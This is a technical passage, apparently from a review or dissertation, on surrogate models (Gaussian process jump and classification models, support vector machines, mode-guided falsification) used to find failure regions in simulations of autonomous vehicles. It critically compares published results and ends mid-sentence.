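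The paper's simplest example is a sine wave that jumps up by 10 at x = 50 and back down at x = 70. A stationary Gaussian process fitted to 100 runs smoothed over both jumps and treated the sine wave as noise, so its uncertainty band was too wide everywhere. With the extra parameter and a local fit, the surrogate followed both the wave and the jumps almost perfectly, and its band widened only near the jumps.

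On a larger test called Phantom, the scores run from 0 to 1 and form two levels with a curved border. In one trial the root-mean-square error was 0.154 for a stationary Gaussian process and 0.121 for the modular jump process, a reduction of about 22%. The same researchers repeated four tests with different divisions of the data, and compared the modular method with Park's jump process, two local methods and, in three of the tests, a stationary process:

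| Test | Parameters | Data points | Trials in which the modular method had the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom | 2 | 10,201 | 96 of 100 |
| Star | 2 | 10,201 | 76 of 100 |
| Modified Michalewicz | 4 | 100,000 | 27 of 30 |
| Factory transport | 4 | 9,503 | 95 of 100 |

Factory transport is the only one of the four based on a real engineering simulation. Vehicles carry material around a plant, and the average transport time jumps as they approach capacity. The modular method consistently performed best here, but only by a small margin. Park's jump process did about as well as the stationary one. The two local methods did worse because the nearest runs were often too far away to be representative.

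Most of these trials used 90% of the data for training. For the transport simulation, that is more than 8,500 runs, or nearly a year of computing if each took an hour, as an underwater mission can. The functions also had only two levels and no noise. In their repeated trials, Flowers and colleagues did not measure how well the standard deviations matched the errors, so the results show that predictions improved but not that uncertainty was better calibrated.

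### How well the models know their own errors

Adjetey and She measured the quality of the whole predicted distribution with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows when the distribution is too wide or too far from the true value. If a model predicts a single number with no band, its CRPS equals its absolute error. The table shows six of the ten methods on two data sets. The first records the yield of carbon nanotubes in 52 experiments. The second contains 17,519 brightness measurements from an electron microscope image.

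| Method | Nanotubes: mean squared error | Nanotubes: CRPS | Image: mean squared error | Image: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treed | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Deep | 1.48 | 0.43 | 1.99 | 0.64 |
| Local, stationary in each neighbourhood | 1.32 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Jump, straight boundary | 1.10 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Jump, curved boundary | 1.38 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Robust local | 1.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

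On the image, both jump processes predicted brightness more accurately than the ordinary local process, but their CRPS was about six times as high. A mean squared error of 0.14 means the average absolute error was at most 0.37. If both measures use the same scale, a CRPS of 0.62 means that the bands were far too wide and the model would have scored better without them. In failure search, bands this wide would waste runs, though they are safer than bands that are too narrow.

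The robust process has by far the best CRPS on the nanotube data, but its score of 0.08 is hard to reconcile with its mean squared error of 1.05. When the prediction is a normal distribution, CRPS cannot be much lower than 0.6 times the absolute error, so both figures could be right only if nearly all of the error came from one of the 52 experiments. The deep Gaussian process did badly on the image, but Adjetey and She tested only one implementation, and others might do better.

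None of the ten methods was a single stationary Gaussian process fitted to all the data. The comparison therefore does not show whether these models estimate their own errors more accurately than the surrogate they are meant to replace.

The jump and robust processes took between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds per prediction on a 2017 laptop, because each scenario needs its own fit. At that rate, comparing 10,000 candidates for the next run would take roughly one to two and a half hours, about as long as a simulated mission. The tester could reduce this time by splitting the work across several computers or considering fewer candidates.

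### Before any run lands in the pocket

All these methods learn about a break from runs on both sides of it. They can be very useful once a run has landed in a pocket, because Part-X can then concentrate on the surrounding box and a Gibbs kernel can shorten the length-scale there without changing it elsewhere. But if every run has missed the pocket, the scores contain no sign of the break.

The eleven equal scores in the worked example favour a long length-scale, so the software would have no reason to shorten a Gibbs kernel's ℓ(x) around the pocket. A jump process would not place a cut between the two runs on either side of the pocket, because treating their scores as independent would make the match about three times less probable at ℓ = 0.3. A clustering algorithm would find nothing to separate, and a tree could not fit a process to a box with no runs in it.

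The tester can answer this by building the suspicion into the prior. A prior that strongly favours short length-scales keeps the band wide between passing runs, and a rule that forces Part-X to keep cutting stops it from labelling a large box too early. This works, but the length-scale has to match the smallest pocket the tester wants to find.

In the worked example, the straddle rule stops sampling a gap once the runs on either side are closer than about 1.8 length-scales. The pocket is 0.04 wide, so the tester needs a length-scale of about 0.022 to keep the search going until no gap is wider than the pocket. That means 25 gaps instead of ten, which takes only 15 more runs on a line. For a pocket that spans a tenth of the range in each of six parameters, a grid fine enough that the pocket can't fit between runs has about a million runs.

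Forced cutting has a similar drawback. If Part-X had to cut the range of each of the F-16's three angles into eighths, it would have 512 boxes. At 30 runs per box, it would need 15,360 runs before choosing any of them adaptively, which is three times its budget. With six parameters, it would need nearly 8 million runs.

The tester needs far fewer runs if they can say where the short length-scale belongs. With six parameters, making the length-scale one-sixth as long everywhere multiplies the number of runs by about 47,000. The increase is only about fourfold if the tester can confine the short length-scale to a box that spans a fifth of every parameter's range. The tester might be able to use the fuel threshold in the vehicle's software to decide where to put that box.

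## The case for predicting pass or fail instead of a score

A tester who only wants to know where a system fails may not need to predict scores. A classifier surrogate predicts pass or fail, so it has to learn where passes turn into failures, but not how far the score jumps there.

In the earlier fuel example, a vehicle's closest distance to its waypoint jumps from 5 metres to 400 when it turns for home early. A smooth surrogate has trouble fitting that jump. But if the mission only requires the vehicle to come within 50 metres of the waypoint, the exact size of the jump doesn't matter, because the vehicle fails whether its closest distance is 60 metres or 4,000.

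### Gaussian process classification

A Gaussian process predicts numbers on a continuous scale, so it needs an extra step to predict a verdict. Gaussian process classification works as follows:

1. The software codes each pass as t = +1 and each failure as t = −1.
2. It assumes a hidden function g(x) over the scenario space, with a Gaussian process prior whose mean is zero. No run ever measures g. A high value means that a pass is likely, and a low value means that a failure is.
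3. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, turns g into a probability of passing. A common choice is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), which gives 50% when g is 0, 88% when it is 2 and 12% when it is −2.
4. The software works out which hidden functions fit the verdicts, by combining the prior with the probability of every observed verdict. The exact answer is not a normal distribution, so the software approximates it with one.
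5. For an untested scenario, this gives the hidden function a mean m(x) and a variance v(x). The software averages the sigmoid over that distribution.

If the sigmoid is the cumulative normal distribution Φ, the average has a simple formula:

p(x) = Φ( m(x) / √(1 + v(x)) )

Here p(x) is the chance of a pass, and 1 − p(x) is the chance of a failure. With a hidden mean of 2, the chance of a pass is 98% if the variance is zero, 84% if it is 3 and 69% if it is 15. Greater uncertainty about g moves the surrogate's prediction closer to 50%.

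The choice of approximation in step 4 matters in practice. In their heart-cell study, Ghosh and colleagues found that Laplace's method took far less computing time than expectation propagation, but it was so much less accurate that they kept the slower method.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine looks for the separating surface directly. Basudhar and Missoum (2010), in *An improved adaptive sampling scheme for the construction of explicit boundaries*, write its decision function as

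s(x) = b + Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the verdict of run i, K is a kernel, b is a constant and the λᵢ are weights of zero or more. The sign of s(x) is the predicted verdict, and the surface lies where s(x) = 0.

Many surfaces may separate the passes from the failures, and the support vector machine uses the one with the widest margin. If the surface is a straight line, the margin is the strip between the parallel lines s(x) = +1 and s(x) = −1, with no runs allowed inside it. Only the runs on the edges of the strip, called support vectors, have weights above zero, so the tester could delete all the others without moving the surface. The kernel lets the surface curve and even close around separate regions.

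Gorodetsky and Marzouk use a softer version without the constant b. It minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖²

where f is the decision function. The first term penalises runs that are inside the margin or on the wrong side, and the second penalises functions that vary sharply. If λ or the kernel's width is too small, the surface bends around individual runs, and if either is too large, it misses real detail.

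On the line of scenarios from 0 to 1, the real edges of the failure region are at 0.43 and 0.47. With a Gaussian process fitted to scores, a more severe failure moved the predicted edge even if the real edge stayed the same. Predicting pass or fail avoids this. Suppose the runs at 0.4 and 0.5 pass and the run at 0.45 fails. A support vector machine with a kernel width of 0.05 and a very small λ, fitted to these three runs, puts the edges near 0.42 and 0.48 whether the failing run scored −1 or −9.

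A plain support vector machine predicts pass or fail without giving a probability. *Reliability assessment using probabilistic support vector machine* (2013) adds a probability of misclassification, which always makes the estimated failure rate more conservative than the plain version's.

### Sampling near the surface

In *Limit state function identification using Support Vector Machines*, Basudhar, Missoum and Harrison Sanchez (2008) proposed predicting pass or fail for problems with discontinuous responses and separate failure regions. Their software spreads runs over the input space, labels each one safe or failed, and fits a surface that separates the two groups. It labels runs by applying a threshold to the response or, if the response jumps, by clustering the results.

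Basudhar and Missoum then added adaptive sampling, which placed new runs on the current surface, where a wrong prediction is most likely, and away from existing runs. Two years later they reported a flaw in this rule, which they call locking. Where the margin is already thin, a new run placed this way barely moves the surface, whether the run passes or fails. If one side has few runs nearby, the surface can therefore stay in the wrong place while the search keeps adding runs on it.

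Their remedy adds one run away from the surface in each cycle. The software finds the support vector that is farthest from any run with the opposite verdict and draws a sphere around it with a radius of half that distance. It then chooses the scenario within the sphere that the current surface places most firmly on the opposite side. If the prediction for that scenario is wrong, the surface moves a long way.

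Gorodetsky and Marzouk combined this kind of sampling with a method for finding the jump in the first place:

1. The software estimates jumps from a few runs along one parameter at a time. The method, polynomial annihilation, cancels the part of the change in score that a smooth polynomial would explain. Where a jump remains, the software halves the interval and looks again, then labels the nearby runs as belonging to the upper or lower side.
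2. It fits a support vector machine to the labels.
3. It picks a random scenario and slides it towards the surface by minimising f(x)². It runs the resulting scenario unless an existing run is closer than a set distance ε.
4. It compares the new score with those of the nearest run on each side, and gives the new run the label of the closer score. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

This method uses scores to create its labels, but the fitted surface does not depend on the size of the jump. On a model of a genetic switch with four parameters, it reached a 1% classification error after about 127 runs. Two earlier methods, which surround the jump with a dense grid, needed 31,379 and 91,250. The comparison favours the support vector machine because the boundary in this model is almost a flat plane, which a few runs are enough to determine. But the method also stayed below 1% error on four more complicated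 boundaries with two parameters, including one made up of a curve and a separate rectangle.

Others have developed the approach further. A Sandia report by Walsh, Aquino and colleagues, *Support Vector Machines for Estimating Decision Boundaries with Numerical Simulations*, adapts it to large simulations. In *An efficient, accurate, and interpretable machine learning method*, Zhu and Estep (2026) also sample near the decision boundary, but they build that boundary from locally linear pieces.

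### An automated car approaching a traffic jam

Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, took the idea of a performance boundary from the work on underwater vehicles and applied Gaussian process classification to a car. The car approaches the last vehicle of a slow traffic jam in a left-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres, and brakes when its radar detects that vehicle. Three parameters vary:

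| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 40 to 70 km/h |
| Speed of the last vehicle in the jam | 5 to 20 km/h |
| Opening angle of the radar | 10 to 25 degrees |

Each run is judged as either a collision or no collision. The researchers used random sampling to create one data set of 100 runs and one of 1,000, and Latin hypercube sampling to create another of each size. They trained a classifier on 90% of each set and tested it on the rest.

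The classifier trained on 90 random runs classified all ten of its test runs correctly, and the one trained on 90 Latin hypercube runs classified nine correctly. Ten test runs are too few to show much, because a classifier with a true error rate of 26% would still get all ten right about 5% of the time. Batsch and colleagues give no error counts for the larger sets.

They also measured how far the estimated boundary moved between the small and large data sets. The greatest distance was 3.75 for Latin hypercube sampling and 4.75 for random sampling, in units that mix km/h and degrees. They conclude that a Latin hypercube is slightly better when runs are scarce, but with only one data set of each kind, a difference of 1 could be chance. The boundaries from the two small sets were up to 4.5 apart, and those from the two large sets were up to 1.25 apart, so the extra runs helped more than the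 choice of design.

The researchers also used the predicted boundary to find scenarios worth testing. In one pair of neighbouring runs, the speeds differed by less than half a kilometre per hour, but the car crashed with a radar angle of 11.36 degrees and stopped in time with one of 13.33 degrees. The narrower beam probably detected the vehicle around the bend too late.

Batsch and colleagues found a single boundary between a region of collisions and a region of safe runs, and both regions were large enough for 90 spread-out runs to reveal them. They left adaptive sampling for future work. The experiment therefore supports using classification to map a boundary, but it did not test whether classification can find small pockets of failure.

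### Classifying first and predicting the score afterwards

The tester can also use a classifier without giving up the score. For their simulated heart cell, Ghosh and colleagues first predict whether the cell will never fire, produce a normal pulse, or never recover. If the prediction is a normal pulse, a second Gaussian process, trained only on normal pulses, predicts its length. Neither Gaussian process has to fit the jump. The cluster-based surrogates described earlier have a similar structure, but here the researchers defined the classes from the cell's behaviour.

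With three classes, the software fits one classifier per class to separate it from the other two, then picks the class with the highest probability. Ghosh and colleagues define certainty as the highest probability minus the second highest. A certainty of 1 means no doubt, and 0 means the top two classes are equally likely. The search moves a swarm of candidate scenarios towards regions of low certainty and stops them before they bunch together.

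They trained the model on 5,000 simulations with four parameters, each controlling how far a drug blocks one of the cell's channels, and tested it on 100,000 others. They compared it with an older method that interpolates between stored results, also using 5,000 simulations:

| | Wrong class | Average error in pulse length |
|---|---|---|
| Classify, then predict | 1.58% | 2.9 ms |
| Interpolation | 13.97% | 18.0 ms |

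Training took 5.5 hours, including the simulations, compared with 44 hours to simulate all 100,000 test cases. Most of the training time went on the classifier.

The low overall error hides a weakness at the boundary. In a case study of a high drug dose, 548 of 2,000 simulated cells never recovered. The model misclassified only 71 cells, or 3.55% of the total, but all 71 were cells that never recovered, so it missed 13% of that class. For safety-critical work, Ghosh and colleagues suggest running the full simulation wherever the certainty is below a limit such as 0.8.

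### Near misses and the first failure

A pass-or-fail classifier does not show the score falling as tests get closer to failure, and that decline probably guided the search to the rare failures in the F-16 tests. Batsch and colleagues propose a separate class for near misses, which would restore some of this information. But the tester then has to choose the limits of that class, and the classifier still does not distinguish a bad near miss from a mild one.

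A classifier also has nothing to separate until at least one run has failed. In Gorodetsky and Marzouk's test with 20 parameters, for example, the score is 1 inside a small sphere of radius 0.125 and −1 outside it. The sphere depends on only three of the parameters, each of which runs from −1 to 1. Their search outlined it with about 475 runs, while an earlier method needed around 10,000.

However, the search started with a single run at the exact centre of the sphere. The sphere fills about 0.1% of the scenario space, so 475 random runs would have a 62% chance of missing it. The result shows that a support vector machine can efficiently outline a pocket that a run has already hit, but it provides little evidence about finding one.

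Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because a surrogate that predicts −1 everywhere is 99.9% accurate in this test. Gorodetsky and Marzouk avoided this by measuring errors only within 0.125 of the sphere's surface.

### A pocket surrounded by passes

Gaussian process classification assumes that the hidden function is smooth, though not the verdict. It therefore has the same problem as in the worked example, where eleven runs on a line all passed but a failure pocket lay midway between the runs at 0.4 and 0.5.

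For a simulator without randomness, the tester can make the sigmoid so steep that the verdict depends only on the sign of the hidden function. With just the two neighbouring runs, the chance of a failure at the pocket's centre is then

( 2 arccos a − arccos ρ ) / ( 2π − 2 arccos ρ )

where a is the correlation between the centre and either neighbour, and ρ is the correlation between the neighbours, as before. The angles are in radians. Both the chance of failure and the certainty depend on the length-scale ℓ:

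| | ℓ = 0.3 | ℓ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 0.04% | 12% |
| Certainty | 0.999 | 0.76 |

With the long length-scale, the classifier is less extreme than the Gaussian process fitted to scores, which put failure 51 standard deviations away. But the pocket's estimated failure chance of one in 2,400 is still too low for it to be chosen for a run while scenarios near a known boundary have a chance close to 50%. A rule that runs a full simulation whenever certainty is below 0.8 would also skip the pocket with the long length-scale, though it would simulate it with the short one.

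When all eleven runs pass, fitting the parameters again favours a misleading choice, a very long length-scale with a very steep sigmoid. Before any runs, each verdict has a 50% chance of being a pass, so the probability of eleven passes cannot exceed one half. These parameters bring it close to that limit, but they also push the predicted chance of failure towards zero everywhere. With a very short length-scale, the verdicts are nearly independent, and the probability of eleven passes is only about one in 2,048.

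With a gentler sigmoid, the predicted chance of failure stays above zero. If the sigmoid is Φ, the prior variance is 1 and the length-scale is very long, the chance of failure after n passes is 1/(n + 2), or 7.7% after eleven. This is more sensible than zero, but it is the same in every gap on the line, so it doesn't help the search choose where to test next.

The support vector machine gets even less information from these runs. In Gorodetsky and Marzouk's version, each run's weight has the same sign as its label. If every label is +1 and the kernel is always positive, the decision function is positive everywhere, whatever the kernel's width, so there is no boundary between the classes to sample near. Their method for finding jumps would not help, because it would estimate a jump of zero from eleven equal scores.

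### Keeping the search from returning to what it knows

Once a search has found one boundary, it tends to stay there. Gorodetsky and Marzouk considered stopping the search when cross-validation showed that the support vector machine classified the existing runs well. They rejected the idea because those runs cluster around the parts of the boundary already found, so good results on them cannot show whether other parts remain. Showing that would require filling the boundary with runs spaced ε apart, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

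Making each batch more diverse spreads runs across the regions where the classifier is already uncertain, but it doesn't make the classifier uncertain about a gap between two passing runs. Ghosh and colleagues added 5,000 runs in batches of 1,000, 500 or 100, and the smallest batches reduced the classification error most, because the search could update its classifier more often and cover more of the uncertain regions. Gorodetsky and Marzouk use random starting points and a minimum spacing for a similar purpose. Basudhar and Missoum's extra run doesn't address such gaps either, since it always lies close to a support vector.

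Gaussian process classification gives some protection against overconfidence in large unexplored areas, because its predictions return to 50% far from any run. Batsch and colleagues saw confidence fall towards the limits of their data. With the steep sigmoid and a single passing run, the predicted chance of failure is 29% at a distance of one length-scale and 46% at two. In the worked example, though, the gap is only a third of the longer length-scale, which is too narrow for the prediction to move back towards 50%. A shorter length-scale would help, but it would require about as many extra runs as with a score-based surrogate.

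Combining models is more promising, because they can fail in different ways. A surrogate fitted to the score can follow near misses, a classifier can outline failure regions where the score jumps at the boundary, and some runs can go to scenarios chosen at random, independently of both models. Only the random runs do not depend on a smooth function, but random testing needs many runs to find a small failure region. If a tester sets aside 200 of 1,000 runs for it, the chance of hitting a region that fills 0.1% of the space is about 18%.

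## The case for using the autonomy's own modes and rules

The methods described so far infer a break from scores or verdicts, so they need runs on both sides of it. But many breaks come from switching conditions that engineers wrote into the vehicle's software. A tester who can read those conditions may find a break without first hitting it by chance. Even if the tester can't read them, a log of the control modes each run entered can help.

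### Labelling each run with its modes

If the software logs its control modes, the tester can label each run with the sequence it followed, such as survey, avoid, return home, and fit a separate Gaussian process to the runs with each label. A jump between two sequences no longer distorts either surrogate, because each is fitted to runs from only one sequence.

Abbas and Fainekos (2011), in *Linear Hybrid System Falsification Through Descent*, describe a simple system that shows why this works. A quantity starts at x, somewhere between 0 and 0.5. It grows until it reaches 1, shrinks to 0.25 and then grows again, always at a rate equal to its current size. After 4 units of time, its value depends on how many switches it has made:

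| Starting value x | Modes entered | Value after 4 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.018 | grow | 54.6x |
| 0.018 to 0.073 | grow, shrink | 0.018/x |
| Above 0.073 | grow, shrink, grow | 3.4x |

The result rises to 1 and falls to 0.25 within the first 15% of the range, then climbs steadily. A stationary Gaussian process would need a short length-scale everywhere to fit this shape without labels, but with labels it has three simple curves to fit.

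Labels can also differ between runs that have the same score. In the worked example, eleven runs all scored 1 and missed a failure pocket between 0.4 and 0.5. If the runs at 0.4 and 0.5 had logged different sequences, the tester would know that a decision changes somewhere between them and could test that gap first. The log would not help the tester find the pocket if both runs had logged the same sequence.

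A tester can't know a scenario's sequence before running it, so a classifier has to predict it, as with surrogates that cluster the outcomes. The classifier can only predict sequences that appear in its training data. Splitting the data by sequence also leaves less for each surrogate. If 1,000 runs follow 50 different sequences, each surrogate has 20 runs on average, and those for rare sequences have far fewer.

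### When the tester sets the category

The method is simplest when the tester chooses the category in advance. In *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) simulated a car merging onto a highway in front of or behind another vehicle, which had one of three kinds of driver. A level-0 driver keeps a constant speed. A level-1 driver adapts to the merging car but assumes that it will not adapt in return. A level-2 driver expects the merging car to adapt, and can be more or less selfish.

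Wang and colleagues fitted one Gaussian process per level and chose tests in batches. Each level's share of the next batch was proportional to exp(ξU), where U is the proportion of its previous tests that failed and ξ sets how strongly the search favours levels with failures. They measured how much of the scenario space lay close to a failure that the search had found. The table gives this as a percentage of the figure from 10,000 or 20,000 random runs, for searches of 400 tests against a single level:

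| Method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| Simulated annealing | 38% | 22% | 8% |
| Subset simulation | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Gaussian process | 78% | 69% | 44% |

The Gaussian process found two widely separated failure regions against the level-2 driver, while subset simulation found only one. But Wang and colleagues did not compare their separate surrogates with a single surrogate fitted to all the levels, so the experiment does not show how much fitting them separately helped. The levels also described the other driver's behaviour, not the control modes of the car under test.

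Their rule for dividing tests among the levels has a drawback too. When they searched all three levels at once, level 0 produced no failures and received fewer tests as the search went on. This saves runs if level 0 is safe, but makes a small pocket of failures there harder to find.

### Measuring the distance to a switch

A tester who knows the switching conditions can search for the switch directly. For example, a vehicle might turn for home when its fuel margin falls below zero. If the margin is 20 minutes with an obstacle at 300 metres and −20 minutes with it at 700 metres, linear interpolation gives an estimate of 500 metres for the switch. The vehicle's closest distances to the waypoint in the same two scenarios might be 3 and 400 metres, which would suggest a switch but not where it happens. A surrogate fitted to the fuel margin could therefore guide the straddle rule, with a threshold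 of zero, towards scenarios near the switch.

Reaching a particular mode may take several switches. Researchers at Arizona State University and their colleagues use a hybrid distance, which consists of two numbers:

1. The smallest number of switches between the current mode and the target mode.
2. The distance to the nearest condition that would bring the system one switch closer.

*Instrumentation and Coverage Analysis of Cyber Physical System Models* (Thekkalore Srinivasa, 2016) illustrates hybrid distance with a three-by-three grid in which each square is a mode. The system is in the top middle square, and the target is the right-hand square in the middle row. The system can reach it in two switches, either right then down or down then right. The right edge of its current square is 0.25 away and the bottom edge is 0.5 away, so the hybrid distance is (2, 0.25), the number of switches followed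 by the distance to the nearer edge. The number of switches takes priority, so a run that gets one switch closer counts as an improvement even if the condition for the next switch is far away.

*Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) used such distances to extend robustness to requirements that involve both modes and measurements. With such a requirement, a tester could score Watchkeeper flights by how close the computer came to registering a ground touch while the aircraft was still airborne.

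Thekkalore Srinivasa also automated some of the preparation. His software looks for switches and for blocks that limit a signal to a range in models built in Simulink, a graphical language for designing control systems. It then adds outputs that record each block's mode and the values that determine that mode. *Requirements driven falsification with coverage metrics* (Dokhanchi, Zutshi and colleagues, 2015) had reported early results from this work.

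### A failure that the black-box search missed

Thekkalore Srinivasa tested the idea on a small model with nine inputs, provided by Toyota. A switch normally outputs x², where x is the ninth input and ranges from −5 to 5. The other eight inputs range from 0 to 100. If four of them are at least 90 and the other four are at most 10, the switch outputs x² − 10 instead. A run fails if the output falls below −8.

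Each of the eight conditions holds in a tenth of its input's range, so all eight hold in one scenario in 100 million. A failure also requires the ninth input to lie within about 1.4 of zero, so random testing would need about 350 million runs on average to find one.

A black-box search uses only the final output. It can bring the output down to zero by adjusting the ninth input, but the other eight have no effect until all their conditions hold. The mode-guided search tested a different requirement, that the output stays above −8 or the run never enters the rare mode. A run violates this only if it enters the mode and its output falls to −8 or below. A low output alone is not enough to give a run a good search score, because "or" takes the larger of the two margins.

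The search can use the distance to the rare mode to determine which changes bring it closer. If all eight inputs start at 50, each is 40 away from its limit, and the straight-line distance to the mode is 113. Moving one input to its limit reduces the distance to 106, even though the output stays the same.

With up to 1,000 tests per search, the black-box search found no failures in 25 attempts. The mode-guided search found one in 21 of 25, after an average of 540 tests. This is a strong result, since the scores around the failure pocket don't indicate that it is nearby. But the problem suits the method unusually well, because each condition depends directly on a single input and the search was given the target mode in advance. In a long mission, by contrast, the fuel margin at a late decision depends on everything the vehicle has done before it.

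In a second experiment, on a model of an engine's air and fuel control, the aim was to put one switch and one signal limiter into chosen modes at the same time. The guided search managed this in all 30 attempts, and random sampling in 20. However, Thekkalore Srinivasa had first lowered a throttle threshold from 90 to 88. The throttle could not exceed 90, so at the original threshold only a value of exactly 90 would have triggered the switch, and knowing a condition does not help a search much when only one exact value meets it.

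The random-sampling figures also look odd. Random sampling succeeded in 20 of 30 attempts, and the successful attempts took an average of only 45 tests, but independent random draws with that success rate should have taken about 400. The success rate may therefore be a poor estimate of how well random sampling would do.

### Reaching a mode and testing it

Entering a mode once does not show that the vehicle behaves safely in it. In the Toyota model, only 28% of the ninth input's range leads to a failure after the switch. A search that stopped at its first run in the rare mode could easily miss the failure, even though the mode would count as covered.

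Abbas and Fainekos therefore first choose a sequence of modes, then look for the most dangerous run that follows it. Their method applies when linear equations describe the system within each mode. From one simulated run, the software calculates a region of starting states that all lead to the same sequence. Within that region, the vehicle's path changes smoothly with the starting state, so the software can calculate how to move the starting state to bring the path closer to an unsafe state. It makes that move, calculates a new region and repeats.

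In their experiments, simulated annealing, a random search method, performed better with this local search added. But the local search needs the system's equations, which is much more than a log provides, and a first run that enters the mode containing the unsafe states. Until a run enters that mode, their measure of distance is infinite, so the search has no direction to follow. The hybrid distance avoids this by counting the mode switches that remain.

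*Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) lists covering every combination of modes among the coverage measures that researchers have explored, but this soon becomes impractical. In the engine model, Thekkalore Srinivasa's software tracked two switches with two modes each and two limiters with three, which makes 36 combinations. A mission with twenty yes-or-no decisions has about a million possible sequences. A tester could instead cover every combination of outcomes for each pair of decisions, which takes only 760 targets, but the tests could still miss a failure that requires four particular decisions. Thekkalore Srinivasa suggests leaving out switches that belong to the simulated environment and concentrating on the controller.

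### Searching a neural network separately

A camera network may cause an abrupt failure by missing an obstacle, but searching all possible images together with all possible driving conditions would be hopeless. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, split the search into steps:

1. Simulate the vehicle with a perfect image classifier and find the driving conditions in which it is safe.
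2. Repeat the simulations with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the wrong one. Only there can classification errors turn a pass into a failure.
4. Give the real network images that match those conditions and look for errors.
5. Simulate the whole vehicle with the errors found, to see whether any of them causes a failure.

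The researchers applied this to an emergency brake on a car approaching a stationary vehicle. Radar measured distances up to 30 metres, and a camera with an image classifier covered anything farther away. They generated 1,000 images of a desert road, varying the stationary vehicle's position across the road, its distance and the brightness. The network AlexNet often missed a vehicle in the middle of the road.

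Some of these errors led to collisions in the full simulation. In one, the car started at 27 mph, 45 metres from the other vehicle, and the robustness was −23.86. When the researchers moved the other vehicle to one side of the image and kept the speed and distance the same, the network recognised it and the robustness rose to 9.09. In three other cases, the car stopped in time despite the error.

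Another network, Inception-v3, failed to recognise the vehicle in one image, although it classified the surrounding images correctly. This failure pocket in the network did not cause the car to fail, because the vehicle in that image was 4.88 metres away, and at that distance the brake relied on radar.

Testing the network separately takes much less computation than simulating a drive for every image, so a tester can sample images densely enough to find such pockets. But the results cover only the images the tester thought to generate. Dreossi and colleagues varied three properties of one road scene and defined by hand how the images corresponded to distances in the simulation. They did not compare their method with a black-box search of the whole system.

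A similar search could test a network that chooses between commands, using the gap between its two highest outputs to measure how close it is to switching commands. The tester would still need to simulate the whole vehicle, because a later command might correct a wrong one.

### When the modes are hidden or have no names

Testers may not have access to the software they are testing. Dreossi and colleagues note that third-party components are often opaque or poorly specified. A supplier could provide a log of the current mode and the margin of each switching condition without releasing its code. That log would be enough to label the runs and measure distances to a switch, provided it includes the relevant conditions.

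A learned controller may have no named modes. A tester could treat every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs as a mode, but a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to label or cover. Written modes do not explain every break either. The underwater vehicle that got stuck in front of a barrier was following a smooth steering law, with no rule switching.

In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) argue that a faithful model with explicit modes may be impractical for highly autonomous vehicles. They instead train a neural network or a decision tree on simulated runs and search this surrogate for failures. They check each predicted failure on the original system, and in the neural-network version they exclude false alarms and search again.

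This method needs no knowledge of the vehicle's rules, and a decision tree can suggest readable conditions for a failure. But the method's training runs use random starting conditions and inputs. In the Toyota model, a million such runs would have about a 1% chance of reaching the rare mode even once, so the surrogate would almost certainly have no example of it to learn from.

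## What direct comparisons of surrogates show

Engineers who design a search method usually compare it with random sampling or a few similar methods. Two groups have tested smooth surrogates and their alternatives on the same problems. A third kept the same smooth surrogate and compared a continuous score with a discrete one. Their results bear on two disputes: whether a search should learn from scores or from pass/fail verdicts, and whether a method that works with two or three parameters still works on a mission with eighteen.

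### Steep slopes and disagreeing neighbours

Mullins and his colleagues built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to find performance boundaries for naval test ranges. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* gives two formulas for choosing its next runs. The first relies on a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel:

a(x) = |∇m(x)|ᵍ · s(x)ᵛ

Here ∇m(x) is the slope of the predicted mean at scenario x, and s(x) is the standard deviation. The exponents g and v set the balance between steep places and uncertain ones. The second formula needs no fitted curve:

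a(x) = V(x)ᵍ · D(x)ᵛ

V(x) is the variance among the scores of the k completed runs nearest to x, and D(x) is their average distance from x. This nearest-neighbour search favours scenarios whose neighbours are far away and differ in their results. It also works with verdicts, because V(x) can be the share of neighbour pairs with different verdicts.

Suppose two of a candidate's four nearest runs passed and two failed. Four of the six pairs have different outcomes, so V(x) is 0.67. With both exponents set to 1, the candidate's value is 0.067 if those runs are 0.1 away on average, and 0.013 if they are 0.02 away. This steers the search toward parts of the boundary with few runs.

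Both formulas multiply two factors, so the result is zero if either factor is zero. A candidate whose four nearest runs all passed has a value of zero, even if those runs are 0.4 away. In the worked example, where eleven runs all scored 1, the predicted mean has no slope and no neighbours disagree, so both formulas give zero everywhere. The maximum standard deviation rule would do better there, because it would at least place new runs in the widest gaps.

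The nearest-neighbour formula is much more useful once a run has failed. With one failure among four neighbours, half of the pairs of neighbours have different outcomes, so the search immediately starts testing around that failure. A Gaussian process with a noise term might treat the same failure as random variation.

### Results on stepped functions

Mullins and colleagues measure a search by its precision, the percentage of runs that lie within 0.01 of the true boundary, and its coverage, the percentage of the boundary region that the runs have sampled. A search that made all its runs at one spot on the boundary would have perfect precision but hardly any coverage.

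The hardest of the dissertation's test functions has three parameters and five possible results, with sudden steps between flat regions. Besides a Sobol sequence, the comparison included LOLA-Voronoi, an existing adaptive method that alternates between filling gaps and sampling where the score changes quickly:

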